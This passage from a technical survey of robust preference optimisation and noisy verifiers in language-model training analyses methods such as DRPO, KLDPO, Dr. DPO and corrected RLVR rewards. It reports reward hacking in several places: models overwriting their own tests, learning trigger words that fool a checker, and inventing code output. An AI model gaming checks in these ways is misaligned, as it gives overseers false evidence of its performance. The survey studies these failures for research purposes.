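Even correct weights can make an estimate very noisy. Suppose π always gives a response that makes up 1 per cent of the data and wins half its comparisons. The response's weight is then 100. With 1,000 comparisons, the importance-weighted estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.157, compared with 0.016 if the response made up half the data. With a perfect preference model, the direct estimate would have no error, while the augmented estimate, which protects against a bad preference model, would still have a standard deviation of 0.111.

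The weights can be very large for long texts. If π makes each of 100 tokens 5 per cent more likely, the weight of the whole response is over 130. Xu, Ye and colleagues therefore clip the weights in training, which gives up some of the protection. In the earlier example, clipping the weight from 100 to 10 would let the correction repair only a tenth of the preference model's error.

### From estimating to training

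Their training method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), maximises V_aug minus the usual KL penalty. The theory assumes that ĝ and μ̂ come from separate data, and that π/μ and π/μ̂ are bounded for every policy in the class. DRPO's win probability then falls short of the best available policy's by at most a constant times

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in μ̂) × (error in ĝ),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class and n is the number of comparisons. The comparison is with the best policy *in the class*, because DRPO optimises its objective over that class directly, as RLHF does. This avoids the problem that AuxDPO was designed to repair.

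If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the corresponding bound for RLHF includes the reward model's error, and the bound for DPO includes the error in the reference policy. DRPO's bound includes the product of these two errors instead, which is 0.01 when both are 0.1. If both errors shrink as n^(−1/4), their product shrinks as 1/√n, no slower than ordinary sampling error. These are upper bounds, and the one for DPO may be pessimistic because, with a flexible policy class and exact Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO's ideal solution does not depend on which model supplied the pairs.

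The clearest test of double robustness concerns estimation. Xu, Ye and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews and estimated how often its reviews beat those of the model before preference training. The true figure was 0.681. In 500 simulations, they replaced the preference model with random numbers, the estimate of μ with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. When both were wrong, the error hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons, but it was much smaller when either one was right.

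The training results are harder to interpret. In summarisation, a GPT-4o judge preferred DRPO to Dr. DPO in 72.5 per cent of cases, to robust DPO in 65.0 per cent and to IPO in 98.5 per cent. IPO and DRPO have the same objective when data is unlimited, so such a large gap suggests that the IPO run went badly. In dialogue, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat RLHF 57 per cent of the time and roughly matched DPO, while DRPO with a more general preference model did best. These runs did not vary which component was wrong, so they support the method more than the explanation of why it works.

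### Preparing for a different dataset

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average loss with a worst case:

minimise over policies the maximum of E_Q[loss], over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ.

Here P is the observed distribution of prompts, pairs and labels, D is a distance between distributions, and ρ is the radius. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this to DPO with two distances.

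KLDPO uses the KL divergence. If the current model gives probability p to a pair's recorded label, the DPO loss for that pair is −log p. The worst distribution weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), which equals p^(−1/τ), so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets most wrong. A smaller τ corresponds to a larger radius.

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of examples into another. This lets an adversary alter the examples themselves, for instance by changing a prompt slightly. Finding the worst such changes exactly is impractical, so WDPO adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input.

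For log-linear policies, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the parameter error shrinks as n^(−1/4) for both methods, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Robustness may not require the slower rate, since *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) proves the n^(−1/2) rate, up to logarithmic factors, for both distances with a regression loss. Both results measure error relative to the best *robust* policy, which may differ from the best policy for the eventual users.

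### Dr. DPO reweights in the opposite direction

Dr. DPO, which did well in the flip experiments, belongs to the same family by name. Its loss is

−β′ log( average of p^(1/β′) ),

where β′ is a second parameter, separate from β. As *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives, this weights each pair in proportion to p^(1/β′). Take two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, so that p is 0.905 and 0.368. At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO gives them weights of 1.42 and 0.58. KLDPO at τ = 1 gives them 0.58 and 1.42.

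Dr. DPO's formula selects the most favourable nearby distribution, although *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, which introduced the method, describes its weighting as a worst case. The paper also states a theorem that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under any distribution within the radius. This cannot be right if "the loss" means the average DPO loss, because the observed distribution is within the radius. In the two-pair example, the average loss under the observed distribution is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 0.1 is 0.17.

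The method can still help with mislabelled pairs, because a model that has learned the general pattern gives them a low p. But it also sharpens real preferences. At the default, β′ = 1, minimising the loss means maximising the average of p. If a share q of people prefer A to B, this average is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p),

where p is now the model's probability for A winning. It keeps rising until p reaches 1 whenever q is above one half, so a 60–40 split becomes a certainty. For β′ above 1, if the policy class can fit the preferences, the exact solution is the same as DPO's with β multiplied by 1 − 1/β′. Random flips pull recorded preferences towards one half and Dr. DPO pushes them away again, along with any preferences that were close to even for good reasons.

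Real training runs stop well short of that limit. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, Pythia-2.8B moved about as far from its reference policy under Dr. DPO as under DPO (KL divergences of 7.96 and 8.32). Its win rate against the preferred responses in the HH-RLHF data was 61.7 per cent with Dr. DPO and 49.0 per cent with DPO. With no labels flipped, the Dr. DPO win rate was only 56.7 per cent. Flipping labels should not improve a model, so these win rates probably vary by several points for other reasons.

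### Which distance, and how far?

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the choice of set, as well as its radius, determines which shifts a method protects against.

| What the adversary may change | Suitable when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of recorded examples (KL) | The mix of prompts or annotators changes | KLDPO |
| The examples, at a cost (Wasserstein) | Users phrase prompts differently | WDPO |
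| Label probabilities for each pair | Preferences are uncertain | DPO-PRO |
| Shares of known groups | One group becomes more common | Group-robust DPO |

A KL set can give a rare group more weight but cannot add a missing one. In the college example, 20 per cent of annotators were poor, and the set needs a radius of 0.223 to include a population that is half poor. But if 10 per cent of pairs are mislabelled, the same radius lets the adversary raise the mislabelled share to about 35 per cent. The loss alone does not distinguish a rare group from mislabelled pairs. Yang and colleagues make the same point about Dr. DPO, since a high loss can also come from an honestly labelled but difficult comparison.

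Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that protecting against changes in the whole data distribution is too cautious, because developers control the prompts and responses but not people's preferences. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets only the label probabilities vary. If q is the recorded probability that A beats B, DPO-PRO trains against the worst-case shift in q of up to √(ρq(1 − q)). At ρ = 0.1, a preference of 0.95 becomes 0.88 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.56. A preference of 0.60 could fall below one half, so the pair is treated as a tie. If a pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the allowed shift is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

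*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines protection for groups, prompts and labels, with a separate radius for each. Its label part lets an adversary flip a share ρ of the labels, and the resulting loss is exactly label smoothing whenever the model agrees with the recorded label. Preparing for noisier labels in future therefore flattens preferences, while correcting for flips that have already happened, as robust DPO does, sharpens them. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and Liu, 2026) extends label protection to whole rankings, where the worst case is the reverse of the model's current order.

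We cannot tell from training data how far future preferences will move, so in practice the radius is a tuning parameter. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues used values of τ from 0.005 to 0.1 on language models. At 0.005, their formula gives a pair about 22,000 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower, so a few difficult pairs can dominate training.

### Results with and without a shift

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mixed fear and anger, with fear dominant, then tested it on mixtures with increasing amounts of anger. DPO performed best when the test mixture matched the training data but got much worse as the two diverged, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable.

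Their results on general benchmarks are less convincing. On Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 scored higher than DPO on instruction following (0.75 against 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but lower on multi-step reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO on different data and got 0.75, 0.20 and 0.38, respectively, which suggests that a better DPO run would have closed most of the gap between the two methods.

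Jian and Yang also compared the methods directly. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, altered the preferences, or did all three. These are the average percentages of test pairs that each model ranked correctly:

| Model and method | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
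| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 88.8 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 86.7 |

On the Qwen model, WDPO gained one to two points under each shift but lost two when there was no shift. On the Llama model, none of the shifts hurt DPO much, and neither alternative improved on it. Jian and Yang's combined method had the best average in every setting on both models. However, ranking accuracy is an imperfect measure of the quality of what a model writes. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO and label smoothing had the highest accuracy on clean test pairs but the lowest win rates.

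Robust objectives can also perform much worse than standard DPO when the labels are clean. Kim, Verma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to design reward functions for a public health programme. With clean labels, DPO had a win rate of 55.0 per cent, compared with 40.0 for Dr. DPO and 35.3 for DPO-PRO, the two robust methods. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the order reversed, with DPO at 45.0 per cent, Dr. DPO at 54.8 and DPO-PRO at 63.9. Both robust methods did better with corrupted labels than with clean ones, which again suggests that something besides robustness affected the scores.

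Their results on UltraFeedback fit the theory better. Judged by GPT-4o-mini, Dr. DPO scored slightly higher than DPO with no labels flipped (44.9 against 43.8 per cent) and with 30 per cent flipped (38.8 against 36.2), but lower with 60 per cent flipped (25.5 against 27.0). When most labels are wrong, sharpening the majority's preference makes the results worse. DPO-PRO, which flattens preferences, did best at that flip rate, scoring 28.0 to 29.0 per cent.

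Simpler corrections have not clearly outperformed DPO on standard tests either. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five seeds. Robust DPO scored 1.1 points higher than DPO, and label smoothing scored 1.0 point higher, but DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds.

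### Failures that neither construction covers

Neither approach corrects a bias that all annotators share. If everyone overrates responses with bullet points, the importance-weighted labels contain that bias, and DRPO's correction would pull even an unbiased preference model towards it. Reweighting the pairs does not help when they all have the same bias. A set that lets labels change may include the unbiased preferences, but the adversary picks the labels that give the highest loss, which need not be closer to the truth.

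Neither construction recovers how strongly people feel. In the college example, DRPO would favour essay advice over information about grants, just as IPO does.

Missing coverage also remains a problem. DRPO's weights are undefined for a response that μ never produces, and the theory for KLDPO and WDPO requires good coverage under every distribution in the set. If an adversary reverses the labels on one narrow topic, neither construction can undo it, because the reversal cannot be detected from the labels alone.

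## Do the same conditions hold for demonstrations and automatically checked rewards?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on demonstrations, and a share ε of them comes from a bad source, such as a careless contractor. If the share is the same for every prompt, the demonstrations follow the mixture

π_mix = (1 − ε) π_good + ε π_bad.

SFT minimises KL(π_mix ‖ π). With unlimited data and a model that can express any distribution, the minimum is zero and the trained policy is π_mix. Since π_mix − π_good = ε(π_bad − π_good), the total variation distance between π_mix and π_good, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses, is at most ε. If 2 per cent of demonstrations are bad, the probability of any kind of response changes by at most two percentage points, and the average of any reward between 0 and 1 falls by at most 0.02.

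Preference training has no such limit. If labels are evenly split between two responses and 2 per cent of them are replaced with labels that all favour the same response, that response's recorded share rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. But at β = 0.01, exact RLHF or DPO gives it a probability of 98 per cent.

The limit for SFT applies to each prompt separately, so a bad source that supplied every demonstration on one medical topic has ε = 1 there. The limit also assumes that the developer samples from the policy. Suppose the good demonstrations for a prompt are spread evenly over 100 wordings, while the bad 5 per cent all use one other wording. Each good wording then has probability 0.0095 and the bad one 0.05, so a developer who always takes the most probable response gets the bad one.

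### When the model cannot keep the sources apart

When a model has limited capacity, a few bad demonstrations can shift everything it does. Suppose each answer is a number and the policy is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose centre is its only parameter. The good demonstrations, 99 per cent of the total, follow such a curve centred on 0, and the bad 1 per cent all give the answer 100. SFT moves the policy's centre to the average of all the demonstrations, which is 1. The share of answers above 0.5 then rises from 31 to 69 per cent, a shift of 38 times ε.

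A network also has to generalize to prompts that have no demonstrations, which the mixture argument does not cover. The rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning in the earlier seed experiments may be an example of this.

Later training can also amplify the effect of a few bad demonstrations. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, describes an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could cheat on programming tasks by overwriting their own tests. Six models first learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained such cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without the demonstrations, two also learned to cheat, but their true performance only levelled off. Removing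 the demonstrations that contained cheating prevented models from inheriting the behaviour.

The formula for the RLHF policy suggests why a share of 1.2 per cent can matter. If a response either passes or fails and β is very small, the formula gives the starting policy restricted to responses that pass. Suppose the starting policy cheats 1.2 per cent of the time and cheating always passes. Cheating then makes up 2.4 per cent of passing responses if honest attempts pass half the time, but 55 per cent if honest attempts pass 1 per cent of the time.

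### Supervised and preference methods on the same flawed data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT, DPO and KTO directly. They built nine datasets, each with a misleading pattern in either 10 or 90 per cent of its examples. In some, the correct response always contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date, that the incorrect one lacked. In others, the correct responses came from a very narrow range, such as arithmetic answers between 1 and 5. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, once per setting, and tested them on a wider range of questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the three models, in per cent, as the share of misleading examples rises from 10 to 90 per cent:

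| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Arithmetic, irrelevant word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions on a document, irrelevant word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a document, irrelevant date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
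| Questions on a document, correct response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing under constraints, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the two remaining writing tasks, accuracy was close to zero in most settings.

The largest drop fits the mixture argument. SFT lost more than three quarters of its accuracy when 90 per cent of the demonstrations said "no answer", and a model that imitates such demonstrations well will seldom answer. DPO lost only 2.5 points on the same data, but it may look robust here only because training hardly changed the model. DPO ran for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000003, while SFT ran for three at 0.00002, and DPO's accuracy on document questions stayed between 28.4 and 31.1 per cent in all eight settings. Its small loss therefore may not contradict the claim that preference training magnifies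 errors.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task. Their results support this conclusion for the particular training recipes they used, but do not show how the objectives themselves rank.

### Checkers that make random mistakes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response, for instance by comparing a final answer with a key or running unit tests. Let R* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The checker accepts wrong responses at a rate ρ₀ (false positives) and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ₁ (false negatives). A correct response therefore earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong one ρ₀, or in one formula:

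expected reward = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) R*.

The formula assumes that the chance of a checking error depends only on whether the response is correct. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, correct responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference between them is 70 per cent of what it would be with a perfect checker. The constant ρ₀ adds the same amount to every response's expected reward, so it does not change the best policy. The factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, known as Youden's index J, has the same effect as dividing β by 0.7. If 20 per cent of the reference policy's responses are correct and β = 0.5, exact training raises this to 65 per cent with a perfect checker and 50 per cent with the noisy one. Reducing β to 0.35 brings the noisy checker's result back to 65 per cent.

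When J = 0, correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward, so the reward carries no information about which are correct. When J is negative, training favours wrong responses.

Many real checkers are well above this threshold. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

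Measuring these error rates normally requires someone to judge the responses. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) avoids this by rewriting a known answer in ways guaranteed to preserve its meaning, so every rejection is an error. It also makes changes that alter the meaning, and any altered answer the verifier accepts is a false positive.

### What group normalisation changes

After subtracting a group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes ρ₀. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups, the average difference between correct and wrong responses after normalisation is

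J / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of responses that the checker accepts. Noise therefore changes the denominator as well as the numerator. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the difference is:

| Responses that are correct | Perfect checker | Noisy checker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.73 | 0.17 |

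A perfect checker's rewards hardly vary once most responses are correct, so dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the few remaining differences. If the checker marks some correct responses as wrong (false negatives), the rewards stay varied, which removes most of this amplification.

Rad and colleagues model training as a continuous process in which the share of wrong responses, p, changes at a rate proportional to −J p²(1 − p)²/√(q(1 − q)). Without a KL penalty, p falls to zero whenever J is positive, so noise affects how fast the model learns but not the final result. They estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. Their equation implies a larger slowdown late in training. In the example, where J is 0.7, going from 50 to 90 per cent correct takes 1.7 times as long as with a perfect checker, and going from 50 to 99 per cent takes 3.3 times as long. A developer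 with a fixed training budget would therefore end up with a less accurate model.

They tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with injected errors. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the test problems before training.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
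| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their analysis of the final stage of training, but that analysis implies the opposite, because the model's errors vanish faster with only false positives than with only false negatives. Their formula does explain the result early in training. At 12.8 per cent accuracy, it gives a normalised difference of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

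### Correcting the reward

If the developer knows both error rates, the corrected reward (R − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), where R is the checker's verdict, equals the true reward on average. In the example, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one, which averages to 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The robust DPO loss uses the same idea.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, point out that group normalisation would cancel this correction, because it removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. They therefore use the corrected values without normalising them. Their second method needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted responses a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones ρ₁ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weights average zero for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average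 the update pushes only against wrong responses, which is still the right direction.

They estimated ρ₁ during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, the second method raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based reward. Using a language model as the only judge did worse than the rule-based reward in every case, and lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 12.6 to 8.7 per cent.

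In another test, the checker wrongly rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others, and accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers. J was at least 0.35 for every format, but uncorrected training lowered accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while training with the second correction raised it to 31.9 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a positive J is enough. However, the correction changes the size of the updates as well as the treatment of errors, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes it as effectively a change in learning rate.

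### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

The independence assumption fails when a feature of a response makes the checker accept it even if the answer is wrong. Suppose a model can either try to solve a problem, which succeeds 20 per cent of the time, or give a wrong answer with a phrase that always makes the checker accept it. Before training, it uses the phrase 1 per cent of the time, so the false-positive rate is 1.2 per cent and J is 0.99. If training can change only how often the model chooses each approach, then under the exact solution at β = 0.1 the model uses the phrase 97 per cent of the time. The false-positive rate rises to 97 per cent, and true accuracy falls from 20 to 0.6 per cent. J stays positive because the checker never rejects a correct answer.

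In practice, training can reinforce the phrase only after the model happens to produce it. To study when this happens, Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors and most systematic false negatives only delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

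False positives did more lasting harm, but how much depended on what else the model did when it used the word that triggered them. When the checker passed any response containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound working. When it passed any response containing "python", the model wrote code and then invented the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent with the "Certainly" checker, 0.6 per cent with the "python" checker and 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker.

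The initial error rate did not predict the damage. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the truth, accuracy levelled off early. Accepting errors on only one side of the truth produced fewer false positives at first but a worse model, because the reward favoured consistent over- or underestimates. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten largely restored learning where accuracy had levelled off. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the trigger behaviour usually remained.

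Some real false positives seem hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that the share of false positives did not grow in any of three model families trained with naturally weak unit tests. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated on certain tasks. Training can therefore reward faulty code on some problems even when the average looks harmless.

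### Why the experiments disagree

Gupta and Joshi argue that much of the disagreement about noisy rewards comes from comparing different kinds of error. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 without noise. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers, so the errors rewarded answers the model was already inclined to give. The loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the keys were wrong to 9.8 when all were wrong.

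Lv and colleagues' result also depends on generalisation between questions. Reversing every reward on a question makes J equal to −1 there, so training on that question alone should make the model worse. The model improves because the skills it learns from the other 60 per cent of questions apply to all of them. However, a Llama model collapsed when only 30 per cent of questions were reversed. The training setup also matters. El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and a fixed number of epochs, found that independent random errors caused losses of up to 30.7 points.

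### Gains from random rewards

If rewards are assigned by coin toss, J is zero and the theory predicts no systematic improvement. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Random updates can therefore strengthen the model's existing behaviours, which may happen to be useful.

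Others think the benchmark is at fault. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirms the gains for this Qwen model but finds little benefit, or even harm, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. This suggests that the test was in Qwen's pre-training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds no discernible improvement from spurious rewards on LiveMathBench, which it uses as a leak-free control.

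Part of the gain may also come from learning the expected format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding one worked example to the prompt, without any training, raised the same model's score from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that the starting scores in several such papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, differ from official or standardised results.

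Researchers have not established whether memorised tests or clipping explains the gains from spurious rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and that the paper's own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that spurious rewards can help a Llama model, but only on two of the tasks tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt can influence what the model learns even when the reward contains no information.

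A developer who sees scores rise under a noisy checker therefore cannot assume the checker caused the improvement. Gupta and Joshi recommend repeating the training with random rewards, using more than one model family, and testing on problems published after the model's pre-training data ends.
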